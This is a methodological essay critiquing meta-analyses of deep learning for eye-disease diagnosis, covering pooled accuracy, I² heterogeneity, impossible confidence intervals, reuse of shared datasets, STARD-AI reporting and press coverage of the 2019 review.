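Liu and colleagues based their main comparison on the 14 studies that tested algorithms and clinicians on the same images, using external data, and pooled the results with a hierarchical model. When both read the same images, the severity of disease, the image quality and the reference standard are the same for both, so none of them can explain a difference in the results. If instead one team tests an algorithm on advanced cases and healthy eyes, and another tests ophthalmologists on the mixed cases of an ordinary clinic, the algorithm will probably score higher even if the ophthalmologists are better at reading images.

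| | Deep learning (95% confidence interval) | Clinicians (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (83.0% to 90.2%) | 86.4% (79.9% to 91.0%) |
| Specificity | 92.5% (85.1% to 96.4%) | 90.5% (80.6% to 95.7%) |

The restriction reduces precision. The point estimates are close, but the intervals are wide, especially for specificity. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, done on the logit scale, the data are compatible with an AI sensitivity of about 79% to 92% if clinicians' sensitivity is 86.4%, and an AI specificity of about 80% to 97% if clinicians' specificity is 90.5%. The calculation treats the two groups as independent. An analysis that used the pairing of results within studies would probably give narrower ranges, but it would need data that many papers do not report.

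Liu and colleagues call the two performances "equivalent". In clinical trials, that word usually means researchers set the largest difference they would tolerate and then showed the true difference was smaller. With a tolerance of five percentage points, these intervals would not establish equivalence. The review found no clear difference, which is a weaker result.

The reviewers also took only the 2x2 table with the highest accuracy from each of the 14 studies. This probably helps explain why pooled sensitivity, at 87%, is higher than the mean of 79% across the 69 studies, even though accuracy usually falls in external tests. For example, a study might test five systems, each with a true sensitivity of 85%, on 100 patients with the disease. If the systems' errors are independent, the highest of the five measured sensitivities will average about 89% by chance alone. The reviewers selected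 clinicians' results in the same way, so the selection may have distorted the comparison between deep learning and clinicians less than it distorted the accuracy reported for each.

A single eye study published after the review shows the same precision problem. In *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, an AI system and general ophthalmologists read the same 300 fundus photographs, 45 of which showed referable diabetic retinopathy. The system detected 44 of the 45 (97.8% sensitivity) and the ophthalmologists detected 41 (91.1%). This difference is only weak evidence that the AI is more sensitive, because only the images on which the two disagreed can show which is better. The system missed one case and the ophthalmologists missed four, so they disagreed on at most five of the 45. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur at least a quarter of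 the time.

The same study is much more informative about specificity, because 255 of the photographs showed no referable retinopathy. The AI system raised 19 false alarms and the ophthalmologists raised one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In a screening programme of 10,000 people, 3% of whom have the disease, the study's error rates imply that the AI system would miss about 7 cases and raise about 720 false alarms, while the ophthalmologists would miss about 27 cases and raise about 38 false alarms. Which is better depends on how many false alarms the programme would accept to find 20 more cases.

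### How the result became a headline

The Lancet's press release, published by Medical Xpress as *First systematic review and meta-analysis suggests AI may be as effective* (2019), led with the claim that AI is as effective as health professionals. CNN ran almost the same headline, "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan annotated CNN's article on a Princeton University website and accused CNN of burying what they saw as the main finding, the poor quality of the research. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they counted nine problems with the article, including a picture of a robot shaking hands with a human.

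The criticism of CNN's headline is fair, though CNN mentioned the lack of good studies in its first sentence and took its emphasis from the journal's press release. AuntMinnieEurope worked from the same press release and put the lack of quality in its headline. Kapoor and Narayanan also repeated the 1% figure, describing it as a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on AI tools follow robust reporting practices.

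In 14 studies from several specialties, deep learning and clinicians, each at their best, had similar accuracy on average, which is a narrower finding than any of the headlines reported. The averages could be similar even if AI were better than clinicians at diagnosing one disease and worse at another. Paul Leeson, a cardiologist at Oxford who founded an AI company, told the Science Media Centre that the reviewers had to combine completely different medical problems and types of imaging. Tessa Cook, a radiologist, concluded in a commentary for the journal that AI was no worse than humans in this narrow body of work but that it might be "too soon to tell".

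Liu and colleagues stressed poor reporting because it limits what reviewers can conclude from the accuracy figures. Most of the studies did not report missing data, so readers can't tell how many patients or images the figures leave out.

The word "validation" was also ambiguous. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, examined 201 papers cited in this review and another one. In 118 of them, "validation" meant tuning, or adjusting the system's settings during development. In 74 it meant testing the finished system, and in nine it meant both. A doctor who reads that a system has been "validated" may therefore mistake a result from development for a test result. Of the 201 papers, 68 had no held-out test data. Liu and colleagues had proposed calling the three sets of images the training set, the tuning set and the validation test set, which keeps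 the ambiguous word but adds "test" to it.

### Clinicians who see only the image

Only four studies in the review gave clinicians the additional clinical information they would normally have, according to the University of Birmingham's *Artificial intelligence may be as effective as health professionals at diagnosing disease* (2019). In the others, clinicians had only the image. Whether that is a fair comparison depends on what the AI system is meant to do.

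In screening for diabetic retinopathy, human graders also work mainly from photographs, so a comparison on images alone is close to the real choice a programme faces between software and a grader. The comparison is much less realistic for an eye clinic, where an ophthalmologist who suspects glaucoma can also measure the pressure in the eye, test side vision and ask about family history. Without this information, the ophthalmologist will probably make more mistakes, and the AI system will look better by comparison than it would in the clinic.

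Later eye studies have handled this in different ways. In *Automated early detection of acute retinal necrosis from ultra-widefield color fundus photography*, seven ophthalmologists looked for a severe, fast-moving infection of the retina without any clinical information. The system was more accurate than the ophthalmologists were on average. However, doctors who suspect this infection would normally know how quickly the patient's sight had worsened and whether the eye was painful. But the ophthalmologists also had a quiet room and no time limit, which may have made them more accurate than on a busy day.

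*Application of a multimodal model integrating optical coherence tomography angiography (OCTA)* instead gave two neuro-ophthalmologists exactly the same information as its model: scans of the blood vessels at the back of the eye and the patient's age, sex and relevant medical history. This allows a fair comparison of how well they interpret that information, but a neuro-ophthalmologist in practice could also examine the patient.

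Leeson doubted that a head-to-head comparison was the right kind of study, since clinicians are more likely to combine an AI result with other information than to compete with it. An accurate system could help little if doctors ignore it or if it makes the same mistakes they do. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers have to let the AI result affect real decisions, preferably in a randomised trial, and track the outcomes. Livia Faes, who co-wrote the review, said in 2019 that there were hardly any such trials.

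### STARD-AI

The review ended with a call for reporting standards that address problems specific to deep learning. STARD, a general checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, already existed and had last undergone a major revision in 2015. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the protocol for an AI version, argued that without specific guidance it was hard to appraise studies or compare their accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the finished guideline, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, in Nature Medicine on 15 September 2025, six years after the review. Liu and Denniston are among its authors.

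STARD-AI lists 40 numbered items for authors to report, whereas tools such as QUADAS help reviewers judge bias. Several of the STARD-AI items correspond to problems in the early diabetic retinopathy studies.

| What authors should report | Why it matters in eye studies |
|---|---|
| Entry criteria for patients and, separately, for data | Researchers may drop blurred photographs before the test begins |
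| How they handled indeterminate results | Specificity can fall sharply when ungradable images count as referable, as in Google's study |
| The threshold, the reason for it, and whether they fixed it in advance | A threshold chosen on the test images inflates accuracy |
| The reference standard and why they chose it | Photographs can miss macular swelling that OCT shows, as in the American trial |
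| The severity of disease, and other diagnoses among people without it | Drusen caused false alarms in the Australian clinic |
| How an external dataset differs from the training data | A test with the same cameras and kind of patient is easier |
| A cross-tabulation of results against the reference standard | Reviewers need the counts for a meta-analysis |

Authors should also state who labelled the images, which devices took them, and whether the share of people with the disease matches the share expected where the system will be used.

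The checklist has gaps for eye research. No item mentions the difference between eyes, images and patients, so authors could address every item and still treat two eyes of one person as independent. No item refers specifically to clinicians used as a comparison group either. One item covers whether the readers of the index test had clinical information. Authors could apply it to the clinicians too, but they would have to think of this themselves, so the information given to clinicians, one of the main weaknesses in the 2019 review, is left partly to their judgement.

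### Whether reporting has improved

Some researchers began to use STARD-AI within months. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), a December study of cancer in tissue samples, includes a table showing where each item appears in the paper and whether it is satisfied, partially satisfied or not applicable. The authors graded their own paper, but readers can check the entries.

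A completed checklist does not guarantee complete reporting. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a study of an AI system that analyses sound, the page references are blank for the intended sample size, for error and fairness analyses, and for all the items on registration, protocol, funding, commercial interests and access to data and code, though some of these may not have applied. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such guidelines, notes that a checklist's length may also discourage authors, and that the effect of STARD-AI depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

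The broadest recent evidence on eye studies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease* (Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 270 studies published up to August 2026. The reviewers confirmed external validation in 130 (48%), compared with 30% in the 2019 review. This suggests progress, but the two samples are very different. The newer review covers only the eye, includes studies that predict the course of disease, and did not require a comparison with clinicians. It also counts tests on a second public dataset as external validation. Excluding those tests, 35% of the studies had an external test in a new clinical population, place or real-world setting.

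Direct comparisons remain uncommon. Of the 270 studies, 49 (18%) compared AI with clinicians, a conventional method or standard care. The reviewers defined comparison strictly, excluding studies where experts only supplied the reference standard. Incomplete reporting of exclusions and ungradable cases was still among the recurrent weaknesses. For 167 studies, the reviewers could not tell which country the data came from without guessing from author affiliations.

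Narrower reviews also found basic information missing. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* assessed 27 studies, published from 2011 to 2024, of AI for detecting swelling of the optic nerve. It used CLAIM, an older checklist for AI in medical imaging. The introduction was the only section in which most of the papers met more than half of the criteria, and the results section was the worst reported. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of AI for AMD, reports that some studies still lacked 2x2 tables or thresholds.

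Approved devices also have gaps in their evidence. A team led by researchers at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London examined 36 approved AI devices for eye images and found no peer-reviewed data on accuracy or outcomes for 19% of them, according to the hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices*. Among 131 evaluations of the other devices, only 52% reported the patients' age, 51% their sex and 21% their ethnicity.

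Most of the studies in the 270-study review, and all of those on optic nerve swelling, appeared before STARD-AI. They show how much room for improvement there was when the guideline came out, but not whether it works. To measure its effect, researchers would need to score comparable papers from before and after September 2025 on the same items, ideally from both journals that require the checklist and journals that do not.

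## The 2021 review of deep learning in medical imaging: high accuracy and extreme heterogeneity

Aggarwal and colleagues asked a broader question than the 2019 review. They accepted any peer-reviewed study in English that measured how accurately a deep learning system identified disease in medical images, whether or not clinicians read the same images. They searched two databases until January 2020 and included 503 studies, compared with 82 in the earlier review. They pooled results for the eye, the lungs and the breast, the areas with the most usable data. The eye analysis covers 82 studies with 143 cohorts. A cohort is one set of patients or images on which a team tested a system.

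Most of the studies had weak designs. Only eight of the 82 used prospectively collected data, 29 had external validation and 25 compared the system with clinicians. No team had calculated in advance how many images its test needed, and the test sets ranged from 12 OCT scans to 86,202 photographs. Twelve scans are far too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Even if all 12 showed disease and the system detected every one, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 74%. The reviewers used QUADAS-2 and found a high or unclear risk of bias from patient selection in 59 of the 82 studies, mostly because of two-gate designs and sampling problems.

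| Disease and image type | AUC (95% CI) | I² for the AUC | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, photographs | 0.939 (0.920–0.958) | 99.9% | 97.6% (97.5–97.7) | 90.2% (88.9–91.6) |
| AMD, photographs | 0.963 (0.948–0.979) | 99.3% | 97.3% (97.1–97.4) | 92.4% (89.6–95.2) |
| Glaucoma, photographs | 0.933 (0.924–0.942) | 99.6% | 88.3% (86.2–90.4) | 91.8% (89.8–93.8) |
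| Diabetic eye disease, OCT | 1.000 (0.999–1.000) | 98.1% | 95.4% (93.7–97.2) | 99.3% (99.1–99.4) |
| AMD, OCT | 0.969 (0.955–0.983) | 99.4% | 99.7% (99.6–99.7) | 93.2% (91.4–95.0) |
| Glaucoma, OCT | 0.964 (0.941–0.986) | 77.7% | Not pooled | Not pooled |

Every I² for these estimates, including those for sensitivity and specificity, is above 98%, except the 77.7% for glaucoma on OCT. The reviewers considered any value above 75% high.

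In diabetic eye disease, most of the OCT studies looked for macular oedema, which a cross-section of the retina shows directly, while the photograph studies looked for retinopathy. The two average AUCs come from different tasks as well as different machines, so the average of 1.000 for OCT is not by itself a reason to replace photographs.

### Why I² comes close to 100%

It is tempting to read an I² of 99% as a sign that the studies disagree enormously. One of the statisticians who introduced the measure in 2002 now warns against this reading. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, stress that I² is a ratio, so it depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much they differ:

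$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here τ is again the standard deviation between studies, and σ is the typical sampling error within a study. As studies get larger, σ shrinks and I² rises, even if τ stays the same.

Suppose true sensitivity averages 90% and varies between studies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. In a study with *n* diseased images, σ² is about 0.9 × 0.1/*n*.

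| Diseased images per study | Sampling error σ (points) | I² | Range of true sensitivity in 95% of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.7 | 29% | 84% to 96% |
| 400 | 1.5 | 80% | 84% to 96% |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 98% | 84% to 96% |
| 40,000 | 0.15 | 99.8% | 84% to 96% |

The systems are equally consistent in all four rows. I² can also be high when systems barely differ. With 40,000 diseased images per study, an I² of 80% would mean a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, which no clinic would notice.

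Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) demonstrated the effect in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, using a meta-analysis of 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They simulated the same trials with 4, 16 and 64 times as many patients, keeping the underlying differences between trials constant. I² rose from 18.6% to 29.2%, 84.8% and 96.0%, while the estimates of τ² varied only at random. They concluded that reviewers should decide whether to pool studies by asking if the differences between them matter clinically, and that τ² is more useful than I² for judging this.

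τ and τ² are more useful than I², but according to *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, only about a quarter of meta-analyses report either. *Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies* found that 31 of 53 diagnostic reviews used I², always on one accuracy measure at a time.

So a hospital can learn very little from an I² of 99.9% about how accurate a system would be there. A prediction interval estimates that accuracy more directly.

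Aggarwal and colleagues do not report prediction intervals, but readers can estimate them. For retinopathy on photographs, the confidence interval for the AUC corresponds to a standard error of 0.0097. Because sampling error within studies is negligible at an I² of 99.9%, the between-study standard deviation, τ, is roughly that standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of cohorts. If all 48 retinopathy cohorts reported an AUC, τ is about 0.067 and the lower limit of the prediction interval is about 0.80. If only 20 did, the lower limit is about 0.85. The same calculation gives lower limits of about 0.90 for AMD and 0.88 for glaucoma on photographs.

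These limits are crude. They assume that AUCs follow a bell curve, which cannot be right so close to 1, and the upper limit for retinopathy is above 1. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution with prediction intervals even when they contain the right share of new results on average. Still, the difference is large enough to matter. If the scores for diseased and healthy eyes follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.939 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 86% each, and an AUC of 0.80 to about 72%, so a hospital at the lower end would see about twice as many errors as the average suggests.

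### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation arises because the reviewers pooled studies that defined disease differently. The retinopathy estimate combines studies of any retinopathy, referable retinopathy and sight-threatening retinopathy. Some AMD studies detected only the wet form, while others graded severity in four or nine steps. One team used OCT scans to predict whether a patient would receive an injection, so its target was a treatment decision. The glaucoma studies range from suspicious optic discs to advanced disease, and specialists disagree about how to define glaucoma.

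Differences in threshold add more heterogeneity. The two thresholds in Google's 2016 study gave sensitivities about seven percentage points apart on the same EyePACS-1 images. In a meta-analysis that pools sensitivity alone, this gap appears as heterogeneity, even though the opposite change in specificity would explain it.

The reference standards include votes by experts, grades from reading centres, routine clinical notes, later follow-up and labels that came with a public dataset. The reviewers recorded nine of the studies as not reporting their standard. The reviewers' categories are also hard to apply consistently. They list Google's 2016 study under "reading centre grader", although panels of ophthalmologists voted on its test images. They list the American trial of IDx-DR under "expert consensus", although a reading centre graded its photographs.

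The studies also used different imaging devices. The photograph category includes ultra-widefield images, which cover much more of the retina than an ordinary fundus photograph and have different colours. One OCT study, at Moorfields Eye Hospital, tested its system on 997 scans from one manufacturer's device and 116 from another's.

The studies also counted different things: images, scans, eyes or patients. A patient-level analysis that classifies people by their worse eye gives the system two chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of healthy eyes and its errors in the two eyes are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of healthy people. The review's entry for the 2017 Singapore study mixes units. It gives the main test set as 71,896 images, then lists two sets of 35,948 "images", which is the number of eyes and exactly half the number of images. For the Australian clinic,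 the review lists 398 patients, but the nurses there photographed 193.

Aggarwal and colleagues recognised most of these sources of variation, but did not divide the studies into subgroups to measure them because they considered this beyond the scope of an overview. Comparing internal and external validation results would have been especially useful, and with 29 externally validated eye studies, they could have done so at least for retinopathy.

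### The same images in several studies

A meta-analysis normally assumes that each study provides independent evidence. The reviewers' list of test sets shows that this assumption often fails. Four studies tested their systems on Messidor-2, the French collection that Google used, and two more used the older Messidor collection, which overlaps with it. Six of the 12 studies of AMD on photographs used images from the Age-Related Eye Disease Study (AREDS), an American trial that photographed the same participants repeatedly over several years. Four of those six have the same first author. Two OCT studies each list 1,000 test scans from the same five centres in the United States and China.

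Reusing images makes the pooled estimate look more precise than it is. Messidor-2 has about 255 images of referable retinopathy. If a system has a sensitivity of 90%, a test on those images has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. Averaging four tests, each on a different set of that size, would reduce the margin to about 1.8 points. But if four systems are tested on the same 255 images and tend to miss the same ones, the margin for their average stays close to 3.7 points.

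Correcting the margin of error also cannot make up for a narrow range of patients and cameras. No matter how many teams use Messidor-2, their results come from patients at three French hospitals, photographed with the same cameras. Studies that share images also tend to agree with each other, so they can hide some of the variation that a new hospital would encounter.

Public images are useful to researchers because they are free and allow direct comparison between systems. *A Global Review of Publicly Available Datasets Containing Fundus Images*, from 2023, covers 127 datasets, 80 of which had no restrictions on use. When several studies use the same images, a reviewer can take one result per dataset or use a model that groups results from the same images. Aggarwal and colleagues don't describe either step.

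### Confidence intervals that pass 100%

Three of the studies concern retinopathy of prematurity, in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the retinas of babies born early. The pooled sensitivity was 0.960, with a confidence interval from 0.913 to 1.008, although sensitivity cannot exceed 1. For specificity, the review's table gives 0.907 with an interval from 0.749 to 1.066, while the text gives the lower limit as 0.907, the same as the estimate. The table's lower limit is probably right, since it makes the interval symmetrical around 0.907, and the figure in the text looks like a copying error.

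The symmetry of the confidence intervals also produces the impossible values above 1. A standard method calculates the limits by adding 1.96 standard errors to the pooled proportion and subtracting the same amount, without capping the result at 1. For sensitivity, the standard error is about 0.024, so the upper limit is 0.960 + 0.047, or 1.007. *Metaprop* (Nyaga, Arbyn and Aerts, 2014) describes the same fault in "metan", a common command in Stata, the program that Aggarwal and colleagues used. The command also drops any study with a result of exactly 0% or 100%, because such a study's estimated standard error is zero.

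Cutting the interval off at 1 would not solve the problem, because the lower limit is also wrong. Converting the same standard errors to the logit scale gives intervals of roughly 87% to 99% for sensitivity and 60% to 98% for specificity. The lower limit for specificity is then well below the published 75%. Two of the three studies also tested the same kind of network on images from the same research project, so even these wider intervals are probably too narrow.

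The reviewers name the bivariate model in their methods section, but that model works on the logit scale and could not have given a limit above 1. The impossible limits must come from the older random-effects method that they also describe using to pool proportions separately. In the eye section, they report a summary ROC curve only for a single glaucoma study with six cohorts, which provided 2x2 tables. Sensitivity was 94% and specificity was 95%, with an interval for specificity of 91% to 97%. This interval extends further below the estimate than above it, as expected for a proportion near 100%.

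The review could have included more of the eye studies in such a model, because 2x2 tables can be rebuilt from the counts in both Google's paper and the American trial.

The interval for sensitivity to retinopathy on photographs in the main results, 97.5% to 97.7%, is also implausibly narrow. In a random-effects average of *k* cohorts, the standard error cannot be smaller than τ/√*k*, where τ is the standard deviation of true sensitivity between cohorts. With at most 48 cohorts, and allowing for rounding, τ can be at most about half a percentage point. Nearly every system would then have a true sensitivity within about one point of 97.6%. Yet the review includes the Singapore study, with 90.5%, and the American trial, with 87.2%.

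A likely explanation is that a few very large studies with results near 100% dominated the average. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* also describes this risk of pooling untransformed proportions. If weights depend on sampling error alone, a study that finds a sensitivity of 99.5% has 18 times the weight of one that finds 90%, given 1,000 diseased images in each. A random-effects model should largely prevent this. If the true sensitivities had a standard deviation (τ) of 3 percentage points across studies, the first study would have only about 9% more weight than the second. The published interval suggests that the calculation allowed for much less variation between studies than there was.

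The pooled figures for retinopathy don't fit together either. A system with a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 90.2% would normally have an AUC of about 0.99. The pooled AUC of 0.939 is the lowest possible for a concave ROC curve through that point. This can happen when the averages come from different sets of studies, because some papers report only an AUC and others only sensitivity and specificity. There may therefore be no system with the combination of figures in the table.

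The review also pooled predictive values, obtaining a positive predictive value of 38.9% and a negative predictive value of 100% for retinopathy on photographs. It notes that predictive values may not be valid when researchers have artificially set the proportion of disease in a test set.

### How far the reviewers trusted their results

Aggarwal and colleagues cautioned that the included studies might not be a reliable source for evaluating accuracy and that the pooled estimates might be too high. In *What is the diagnostic accuracy of deep learning algorithms on medical imaging*, a summary for the publisher's website, they attributed much of the uncertainty to a lack of agreement on how to conduct and report such studies. The problems they listed were poor datasets, a shortage of prospective and external tests, and inconsistent reporting. They expected STARD-AI, which their group was developing,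 to appear later in 2021.

This criticism is more valuable than the averages, and it came from a team with ties to industry. Two members worked for Google Health, another advised it, and a fourth held a patent on a system for detecting retinal disease.

The 2021 review is inconsistent about whether the accuracy of deep learning is clinically acceptable. Near the start of its discussion, it calls the accuracy "high and clinically acceptable", but later it says it is "difficult to determine if they are clinically acceptable". The second statement is better supported. The review attributes the uncertainty to the studies and to real differences between them, but better studies would not have prevented a confidence interval from passing 100%.

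### Cataract in 2026

*Image-Based Deep Learning for Cataract Diagnosis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows which of these problems have persisted. The review pooled 63 studies of AI for cataract, a clouding of the lens that is the leading cause of blindness worldwide. It describes the 82 eye studies in the 2021 review as not involving cataract, although two concerned cataract in children. Neither of those two was in the earlier meta-analysis.

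The statistics are better than in the previous review. Li and colleagues required a 2x2 table from every study, which excluded 46 papers, and pooled sensitivity and specificity with a bivariate model. Sensitivity was 96% and specificity 98% for detecting cataract, and 94% and 97% for classifying cataracts by severity or type. No confidence interval exceeds 100%, but heterogeneity is still extreme, with I² values between 95% and 98.6%.

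The review gave no average for one type of cataract because its I² was 100%, yet it pooled other groups with an I² of 99%. The difference between 99% and 100% could easily come from the size of the studies.

The evidence has the same weaknesses as before. Only one of the 63 studies had set its sample size in advance, and only 12 (19%) had external validation, compared with 35% of the eye studies in the 2021 review. When a study had not fixed its threshold in advance, the reviewers used the result at the threshold it reported as optimal, which probably overstates the systems' accuracy.

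Dependence between results may be a bigger problem than in the 2021 review. The main analyses contain 97 two-by-two tables, and the reviewers assumed that tables from the same study were independent. The 17 studies that sorted cataracts by severity or type supplied 52 of the 97 tables. Of the 63 studies, 31 took their images from public collections. At least 12 used ODIR, a collection of fundus photographs from Chinese medical centres, and another 12 used images from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. Two papers by the same first author both list 6,424 training images from the same Beijing hospital, and their test sets contain 1,607 and 1,606 images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that overlap between public collections may have biased their results.

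They did make the comparison that was missing in 2021.

| Detecting cataract | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| Studies (2x2 tables) | 38 (54) | 8 (15) |
| Sensitivity (95% CI) | 96% (95–97) | 87% (81–92) |
| Specificity (95% CI) | 98% (97–98) | 93% (86–96) |

On images from a new source, the share of cataracts missed rises from 4% to 13%, and the share of healthy eyes wrongly flagged from 2% to 7%. The two columns come from partly different studies, so differences between the systems may explain some of these increases. Results also vary widely around the average for external validation. A rough calculation from that average's confidence interval, treating the 15 tables as independent, gives a prediction interval for sensitivity of about 45% to 98%.

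The direct comparisons with human experts support the same conclusion. The review gives the number of these studies as six in one place and seven in another. In them, deep learning had a sensitivity of 72% to 93% and a specificity of 64% to 99%. The experts had a pooled sensitivity of 93% and a pooled specificity of 95%, though with wide confidence intervals. The highest sensitivity of any AI system in these studies was therefore about equal to the experts' pooled sensitivity, and below the 96% reported in the review's abstract.

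## The Cochrane review of AI for wet macular degeneration

In Li and colleagues' cataract review, algorithms missed about three times as many cataracts on images from a new source as on images from the source of their training data. In Cochrane's review of AI for wet AMD, which Kang, Lo and colleagues published in October 2024, algorithms with external validation seemed to do slightly better than the others, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 99%. However, there were only three of them, and the reviewers had little confidence in the figures.

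### From 36 studies to two averages

The reviewers wanted to know how well AI would work for triage, which here means picking out people who need to see a retinal specialist soon. They included studies that compared an algorithm with human readers on retinal images of people with AMD who were attending eye clinics and not yet receiving treatment for the wet form. They found 36 studies with 40 sets of results, and could pool data from 28 of the studies, covering 31 algorithms.

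The other nine algorithms came from eight small studies. Their reported sensitivities were all at least 95%, but the datasets had between 21 and 218 participants. If half the people in a dataset of 46 had wet AMD and an algorithm detected all 23, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would still start at about 85%. (The abstract also gives these numbers the other way round, as nine studies with eight algorithms, but only eight studies with nine algorithms fits the totals.)

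The rule of taking one set of results per study keeps a paper that tests many networks from dominating the average. Leng, Shi and colleagues (2023) had no such rule in *Deep learning for detection of age-related macular degeneration* and pooled 56 models from 18 studies. One of those studies tested five networks on the same two collections of scans, so its images counted five times.

Merging the classes of a multi-class algorithm takes more judgement. Suppose an algorithm sorts OCT scans into four classes, and researchers test it on 100 scans from each class.

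| True diagnosis | Called wet AMD | Given another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet AMD | – | 8 | 92 |
| Dry AMD | 9 | 15 | 76 |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Normal | 1 | 9 | 90 |

To build a 2x2 table for wet AMD, a reviewer merges the last three rows into one negative group. This gives 92 true positives, 8 false negatives, 15 false positives and 285 true negatives, so sensitivity is 92% and specificity is 95%. The algorithm labelled only 86% of the scans correctly across the original classes, but the 2x2 table does not count 34 of its errors because they confuse one negative class with another. This is mostly reasonable for triage of wet AMD, since mistaking dry AMD for a normal eye does not delay an urgent injection, although mistaking diabetic macular oedema for a normal eye might.

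The merged specificity also depends on which negative scans the researchers collected, and the included studies used various control groups. The same algorithm would have a specificity of 99% if all the negatives were normal eyes, but 91% if they all had dry AMD. The 91% figure matters most for a review of people who already have AMD.

Multi-class algorithms also make it harder to assume a common threshold, as the reviewers' bivariate model did. Such an algorithm usually gives each class a score and picks the highest. With four classes, wet AMD can be picked with a score of 30%, whereas with two it needs more than 50%. Two algorithms that give a scan the same score for wet AMD can therefore differ on whether it counts as positive.

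### What a specificity of 76% to 100% means

The table shows both pooled results, along with what they would mean for 10,000 people of whom 100 have wet AMD.

| | Three externally validated algorithms | The other 28 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 27,872 | 33,409 |
| Sensitivity (95% CI) | 94% (90–97) | 93% (89–96) |
| Specificity (95% CI) | 99% (76–100) | 96% (94–98) |
| Missed cases | 6 | 7 |
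| False positives | 99 | 396 |
| False positives at the lower limit for specificity | 2,376 | 594 |

At the point estimate, about half of the people the externally validated algorithms flag have wet AMD. At the lower limit, fewer than 4% do, so specialists would see about 25 people without the disease for every one with it. A clinic could manage the first workload, but the second would probably make the system useless for triage.

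The interval is wide because there are only three studies and their results differ, even though they include almost 28,000 images. A rough calculation that ignores sampling error within the studies gives a between-study standard deviation of about 3 on the logit scale. Specificity is then about 83% at one standard deviation below the average and 99.95% at one above. The 95% prediction interval covers nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%, so these studies give a new clinic almost no information about the specificity it should expect.

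Many doctors will read a shorter version of the review, such as its plain-language summary or *Cochrane corner* (Ong, Hogg and Keane, 2025), a two-page commentary in the journal Eye. The data cannot support the conclusion that external validation goes with a quarter as many false positives, but a reader would naturally draw it from the plain-language summary, which gives the figures of 99 and 396 false positives without any range. Of the other 28 algorithms, eight had internal validation and 20 had results from a development set. The summary describes all 28 as "evaluated solely on training data", but neither kind of evaluation is the same as testing an algorithm on the images it learned from.

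The reviewers' conclusion is also too favourable. They write that an algorithm may find most people with wet AMD "without increasing unnecessary referrals" in primary or specialty care, but an interval that allows for 2,376 false positives does not rule out a large increase. The studies drew patients mostly from hospitals, so they provide little direct evidence about primary care.

The summary's title asks whether AI is better than humans, and its first key message is that AI "may be comparably accurate". The review could not answer that question because the human graders' readings were the reference standard. A sensitivity of 94% means that the algorithms flagged 94% of the images that the graders called wet AMD. Any disagreement with the graders counted as an error by the algorithm. To compare the two, researchers would need to test both against a different reference standard, such as angiography,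 in which an injected dye shows leaking blood vessels.

### Why the external results do not show that accuracy generalises

External results that are about as good as internal ones could mean that algorithms keep their accuracy on new images, but they could also have other causes.

Selection may bias comparisons between internal and external results from different studies. By the review's counts, 25 of the 28 studies in the meta-analysis have no external result, and their algorithms might have done much worse on new images. Researchers may also be more willing to publish an external test when it goes well. Comparing the same algorithm's results in both settings, at the same threshold, is more informative. The Singapore team tested its algorithm for diabetic retinopathy this way, and specificity ranged from 73% to 92% across ten other datasets.

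The external tests may also have been easy. Kang and colleagues judged all of them to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of two-gate designs or inappropriate exclusion of images or participants. The share of images with wet AMD ranged from 0.3% to 49%. In a screening programme, the share would be far below 49%, and samples with such a high share tend to contain more advanced disease.

The comparison also has little statistical power, because its confidence interval is compatible with a fall in specificity from 96% to 76% on new images.

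The same caution applies to the comparison of image types. Among the 28 algorithms, specificity was 97% with OCT scans, 94% with fundus photographs and 96% with several image types combined. The differences were not statistically significant (P = 0.239), and the plain-language summary describes performance as similar, but only six algorithms used photographs alone. If the averages are right, photographs produce twice as many false positives as OCT, a difference a clinic would notice.

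### Low certainty and moderate certainty

Kang and colleagues rated the certainty of both pooled results as low on the GRADE scale and described the evidence overall as "low- to very low-certainty". A low rating means that the true accuracy may differ substantially from the estimate, and a very low rating means that it probably does.

The reviewers' stated concerns were that participants did not resemble real patients, validation was inadequate, reporting was probably selective, and prevalence varied widely. Only four of the 36 studies described the participants' demographics, so readers cannot check even the patients' ages in most of the studies. The interval for external specificity would alone justify lowering the rating.

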